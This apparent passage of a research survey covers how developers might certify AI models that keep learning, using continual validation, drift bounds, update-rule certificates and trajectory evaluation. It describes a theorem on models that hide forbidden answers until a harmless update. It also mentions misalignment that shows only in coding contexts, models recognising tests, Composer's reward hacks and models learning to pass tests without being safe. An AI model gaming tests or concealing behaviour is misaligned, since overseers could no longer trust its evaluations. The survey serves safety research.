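Continual validation needs a large supply of new cases with known answers, and Sun and colleagues can simulate as many as they need. To test the shopping agent, software generates simulated customers whose purchases don't depend on the new feature, so any decision to launch it is a mistake and nobody has to label the cases. The agents' calculations also run in ordinary code, so the validator could test most decision rules without paying for calls to a language model.

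Endless new tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests are much harder to produce, because a person or another model has to write each request and judge the reply. If a grader wrongly marked just 1 in 1,000 safe replies as unsafe, a perfect model would still fail the 1,840-case test 84% of the time. A developer could more easily apply the method where software can create the tests and check the results, such as testing whether a coding agent stays within its file permissions in a simulated project.

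The guarantee also assumes that simulated cases have the same distribution as real ones in the tested scenarios, and that the agent can't tell them apart. That seems reasonable for a table of purchases, but language models often recognize when they are being tested. In scenarios outside the validation set, the drug agent's false positive rate usually stayed within 5%, but it reached 5.8% in a few where volunteers' results affected whether they dropped out.

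The agent's memory also has to stay frozen between validated updates, because an agent that learns from each study becomes a new version after each one. This condition is difficult for products with stored memory to meet, since a chatbot that saves a note after one conversation would need to be validated again before the next.

### When the permitted changes add up

For some properties, live traffic can provide unlimited fresh test cases that need no labels. Usama and Qadir's leakage certificate limits how many decisions one update changes outside its declared area. They use live traffic to extend the certificate to a whole series of updates, and call the result a scope-drift bound.

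If a request falls outside the declared areas of all the updates so far and the current model answers it differently from the original, at least one update must have changed the answer. The share of traffic affected in this way therefore can't exceed the sum of the individual updates' leakage. Usama and Qadir certify update *t* with the same kind of shrinking error share, so the chance that any of the limits is ever wrong stays below 5%. Balachandran likewise covers a series of DISCERN certificates with one error budget.

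But the error budget controls only the chance of a wrong certificate. The changes that correct certificates allow can still add up. If each update may leak a fraction ε, the bound reaches 100% after about 1/ε updates and no longer guarantees anything. With an update every five hours, that takes about four days (20 updates) at 5% leakage and about three weeks at 1%. Getting leakage much below 1% would be difficult without more consistent server software, because re-batching alone changes roughly 1% of an unchanged model's multiple-choice decisions.

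Usama and Qadir tested the bound on a chain of four updates: medical, legal, news policy and edited facts. The table shows the share of traffic that was outside all four declared areas and got a different decision than the original model would have given.

| Model and training | Actual drift | Limit from adding certificates | Limit from direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 19.0% | – | – |
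| Qwen, anchored | 4.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama, ordinary | 41.1% | – | – |
| Llama, anchored | 5.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% |

Comparing the latest model directly with the original gave much tighter limits than adding up four certificates. But like a drift budget, the comparison measures accumulated change without preventing it.

The guarantee's coverage also shrinks. The bound doesn't limit changes in the four declared areas, which made up about 41% of the test traffic. If later updates had other declared areas, the bound could eventually apply to very little of what users ask.

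Continual validation avoids this kind of accumulation because it measures each version against a fixed standard of correctness, but it needs known answers. Both methods also need fresh cases. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that reusing cases voids standard guarantees because later updates can adapt to earlier results.

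## Can any fixed suite certify an open-ended stream of updates?

Continual validation needs new test cases for every update, but the cases in a regression suite mostly stay the same. Whether a fixed suite can certify an endless series of updates depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| The version we tested meets the standard | Enough independent, correctly graded cases of the kind users send |
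| The next version will also meet it, without a test | A proof that covers every version the update could produce |
| Every version meets it, because we rerun the suite each time | Fresh cases, an error budget for the whole series, and users whose requests don't change |
| No version will cause a harm that the suite doesn't test for | A limit on what any version can do, whatever it has learned |

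A suite can support the claim about the tested version, within the limits of the rule of three, but the other claims need more than a passing score.

### Identical answers, different updates

Two models can give the same answer to every question and still react very differently to the same training. The simplest example has two weights:

f(x) = w₂w₁x.

Suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights, which are (1, 1) in model A and (10, 0.1) in model B. The product of the weights is 1 in both cases, so both models return whatever number they receive, and their outputs would match on any set of test inputs.

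In gradient descent, the usual training method, each weight changes by the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Because the model multiplies its weights together, the slope for each weight depends on the other one. If η is the step size and *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the input, one step gives

w₁ → w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ → w₂ − ηgw₁.

With η = 0.1 and *g* = 1, both of model A's weights fall to 0.9, while model B's become 9.99 and −0.9. The models gave the same output for every input before the update, but for an input of 1, model A now returns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and model B returns 9.99 × (−0.9) ≈ −8.99.

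With these values of η and *g*, the new product is 1.01 − 0.1(w₁² + w₂²). The sum of squares can be any number from 2 upward while the original product stays at 1. The next update can therefore produce 0.81 or any lower number, and knowing all of a model's answers isn't enough to determine which.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general version. If a model never gives certain forbidden answers before or after one training step, another model can match its answers exactly before that step and give a chosen forbidden answer afterward. The construction inserts a matrix and its inverse between two layers. The two cancel out in every answer but change the effect of training, as the factors of 10 and 0.1 do in model B.

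The proof needs a few mild conditions, such as that the model makes some error on the training data, because otherwise the step would change nothing. The data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows in proportion to the size of its hidden layer. No amount of input-output testing can therefore certify how a model will behave after an update. Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated language models that passed standard tests of safety, honesty or privacy and then failed them after one harmless update.

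### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces them, though they think milder forms may occur naturally, such as failures after several harmless updates.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety depends on a small set of directions in the space of possible weights. The first training steps may not move the weights along those directions, but later steps tend to turn toward them. The paper proves that safety must degrade if the model and the new task meet certain conditions. The decline is gradual, unlike a hidden fault triggered by a single step, so a developer could watch for it by testing during fine-tuning.

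A developer's own record may be more informative than either result. If 300 updates from the same training process have all passed a reliable test, and the next one is a similar independent draw, its chance of failing is below about 1% by the rule of three. With an update every five hours, collecting that record would take about two months. But successive updates build on each other, so they aren't independent, and a change to the training process would make the old record much less relevant.

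The theorem also doesn't cover tests that look at more than the original model's answers. In the two-weight example, a tester who could see the weights might raise the second one by 0.1. Model A's product would rise from 1 to 1.1, while model B's would double. The same idea applies to larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) refers to "safety basins", regions of weights in which a model stays safe, and suggests that training examples with large gradients may push a model out of them. A tester could make small random changes to a language model's weights and rerun the suite to see how close the model is to the edge of its basin. With billions of weights, though, random changes could easily miss the direction that training will take.

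The developer could also restrict the update. With a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.1, model B's product would fall only to about 0.90. Or the developer could test the updated model, since an answer of −8.99 would fail immediately. Cursor tests every Composer candidate this way. The theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for systems that use an update before anyone tests it, as in test-time training or an adapter that learns on a phone.

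### Certifying the update rule

A developer who can't test each updated model could try to certify the rule that produces the updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update mechanism *M* as one that satisfies

E[φ(θ + *M*(θ, *D*′), *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every dataset *D*′,

where θ is the current set of weights, *M*(θ, *D*′) is the change that training makes to it, and φ is the penalty for a bad answer. The condition has to hold even if an attacker chose the data. Keeping the weights inside a certified region satisfies it, though so far only for small networks or small trainable layers. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* describes a similar check for adapters on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted about 35% of the safe updates, but its guarantee relied on estimates of how strongly the model reacts to weight changes.

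Some properties hold for every possible set of weights because of how the model is built. If a model multiplies its input by e^w, its output always rises with the input, because e^w is positive for any w. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a network layer used to model gene regulation. The layer keeps its guaranteed monotone behavior whatever the data or training method, so the proof certifies even versions that nobody has tested, but only for this narrow property. A model whose output always rises with its input can still be wrong every time, and it is hard to see how to build refusal of dangerous requests into a model in the same way.

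Another approach is to calculate every set of weights that training could reach. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) does this when at most *k* training examples could differ. The method could suit a company that retrains a small model on mostly the same data. Composer trains on new interactions in every cycle, so almost all the examples could differ, and the set of reachable weights would probably be too large to be useful.

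*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which put the guarantee on the training method. The user sets a confidence level and a limit on some unwanted behavior, and the algorithm may return a model only if there is enough evidence that it meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to language models. Its algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on how harmful the candidate's replies are. If that bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

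This approach certifies the rule by including a test in it, so the developer still needs new test data for each update. It also doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained. For that case, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents a method that rejects some of the model's outputs during use to keep the expected risk below a limit.

A certificate for an update rule applies only while the rule stays the same. Cursor changed Composer's reward twice, each time after discovering a reward hack, and either change would have required a new certificate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems that revise their own methods of improvement. A model that writes new code for each update, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, might use a different rule every time.

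### Rerunning the suite on every version

Bakman and colleagues' theorem no longer applies if the developer tests every updated model before release, but automated tests have a different limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test program can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject every other possible update.

The proof uses a hypothetical update that runs the test on itself, then gives a wrong answer if the test accepts it and the right answer if the test rejects it. The test's verdict is therefore wrong either way. Adding randomness or hiding the test's code doesn't restore the guarantee.

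This problem is less serious in practice than it might seem. A developer who cares mostly about safety can use a strict test and accept losing some good updates. For example, the developer could release an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, which avoids bad updates but misses infinitely many good ones. The problem disappears if every model has a time limit, because an update can't finish running a test that takes longer than its limit. The guarantee then covers only what the model does within that limit.

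Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong without any trickery. Suppose a model can solve all ten tasks in a suite, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the model fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, all of which passed, the score has risen from zero to five, but the model can now solve only five of the tasks at all, down from ten. They recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which for Composer might mean tasks too long to fit into a five-hour cycle.

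Reusing the same questions can also make a good score less informative about other inputs. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) gives the extreme case of a function that equals zero on every test input and can take any value elsewhere. If someone chose this function after seeing the inputs, a perfect score on a million of them would prove nothing about the rest. Real models are less extreme, but Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that they may overfit to tests that developers run continually, especially if the results feed back into learning. Keeping the questions out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because a developer who releases only the candidates that pass is still selecting models that do well on those questions.

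A fault can also appear only in contexts that the suite leaves out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it still gave many when the prompt had a coding-related context. Rerunning the standard questions after every update could miss this fault indefinitely.

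Even a good suite becomes outdated when people start using the model differently. Suppose a suite supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and 5% of later requests are of a kind it didn't include. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 5.3%, even if the model hasn't changed. The developer can add cases from recent traffic, but the suite is then no longer fixed.

Correct answers can change too. Chan suggests metamorphic tests, which check that a model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. That test would still work after the laws changed, but a car that broke them both day and night would pass it. Chan thinks such tests are probably not enough on their own.

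### New abilities

Someone writing a test suite for a simple chatbot would have no reason to test how the chatbot supervises other agents. If the chatbot later learns to do that, the old tests would not measure the new risk, even if it passed all of them.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes how a team expanded the checks on its own open-source agent software over a series of releases. The original checks on what actions an agent may take held in every release. Over six later releases, the team added six new families of checks for areas such as memory, honesty about what the system knows, and groups of agents working together. The original checks were still useful, but someone had to notice that they didn't cover these areas.

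The best protection against abilities that nobody foresaw may be to limit their effects. An agent with no network connection can't send a stolen file over the internet, whatever it has learned. This works for actions that software can block, but it is much less useful for a chatbot, whose advice may itself be harmful.

### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a system's behavior changes as it learns, which they call its trajectory, instead of only the version at release. They describe behavior in terms of capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). Evaluators would try to learn which combinations of capabilities and propensities the system can reach, how likely each one is, and where a particular deployed system is heading.

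The proposed sandboxes would supply data for both purposes. Each simulated history would give examples of a system's state, the experiences that followed and its later measured behavior. A monitor could train on these examples to estimate, for instance, the chance that an assistant's refusal rate will fall below 95% in the next month. It should also report how uncertain the forecast is.

Current benchmarks cover only part of this problem. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives systems a sequence of problems in a changing environment. It rewards them for learning from earlier problems, but doesn't measure whether they become less safe.

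Besides harmful attractors that the sandboxes never reach, this kind of evaluation may face chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two nearly identical versions doubled every ten sessions, a 0.1% difference would reach about 100% after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 sessions. Nobody knows whether learning language models behave like this. One pair of diverging histories could show that they do, but they might still be chaotic even if every pair tested stayed stable.

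Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to avoid these problems, for example with a contractive update rule, which makes two versions more alike when they have the same experiences. If each update reduced the difference by 10%, only about 1% would remain after 44 updates. That would make forecasts easier, but the system would also gradually lose the effects of older experience, possibly including some of its safety training. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* supports research on trajectories but says it hasn't adequately considered whether the obstacles can be overcome. It puts more emphasis on reversible updates and on memory that people can read and edit.

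Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. They say output filters aren't enough because they may miss new abilities or detect them too late. They agree that fine-tuning and red teaming a model before release also explore what it could become, but say those tests ignore the particular experiences a deployed system will have. If users build agents that no developer could test in advance, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that another reason to study trajectories. They also rule out full tests after every learning step for systems that learn separately from each user, though this objection doesn't apply to one shared model like Composer.

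The most serious objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and hidden attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and say that only experiments can settle it. Trajectory evaluation is therefore still a research program and can't yet support a certificate.

### Test results that expire

In a January 2026 publication from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez argued that a learning model's test results become less valid over time. Barez also worked on the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues. He wants test reports to state how long results should remain valid and what would trigger a new test. He also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned and separating the parts that keep it safe from the parts that learn.

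Barez warns that constant retesting could teach a model to pass tests instead of being safe. He would also check the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates, and might find damage before the model's answers changed. Bakman and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the check uses the model's internals.

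He acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such mechanisms through training. Confirming that a mechanism is intact may also not be enough. Guo and colleagues' retrained models kept their internal signal for refusing but often complied anyway, so a check for that signal alone could have passed them.

### Are frequent frozen releases enough?

Developers might avoid much of this by releasing only tested snapshots and keeping their weights fixed during deployment. They would then never have to vouch for an untested version, but the problems of rerunning a suite would remain.

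*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that stored memory and long inputs can replace live weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers a similar argument, with the analogy that airplanes didn't need flapping wings to fly. If this is right, users would lose little from slower releases, which would leave time for red teaming.

But stored memory can still change a product's behavior when its weights are frozen. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that evaluators would struggle to reproduce months of real memory before release, because each entry may depend on a long chain of earlier events. Developers would still have to test accounts with a long history, or limit what memory can affect.

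Some work may also require weight updates. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields of knowledge on their own, but thinks they would have to update their weights to do it. The post suggests that companies might keep such open-ended learners mostly in-house and release frozen snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. The companies' own researchers would then be working with versions that had not yet been through those tests.
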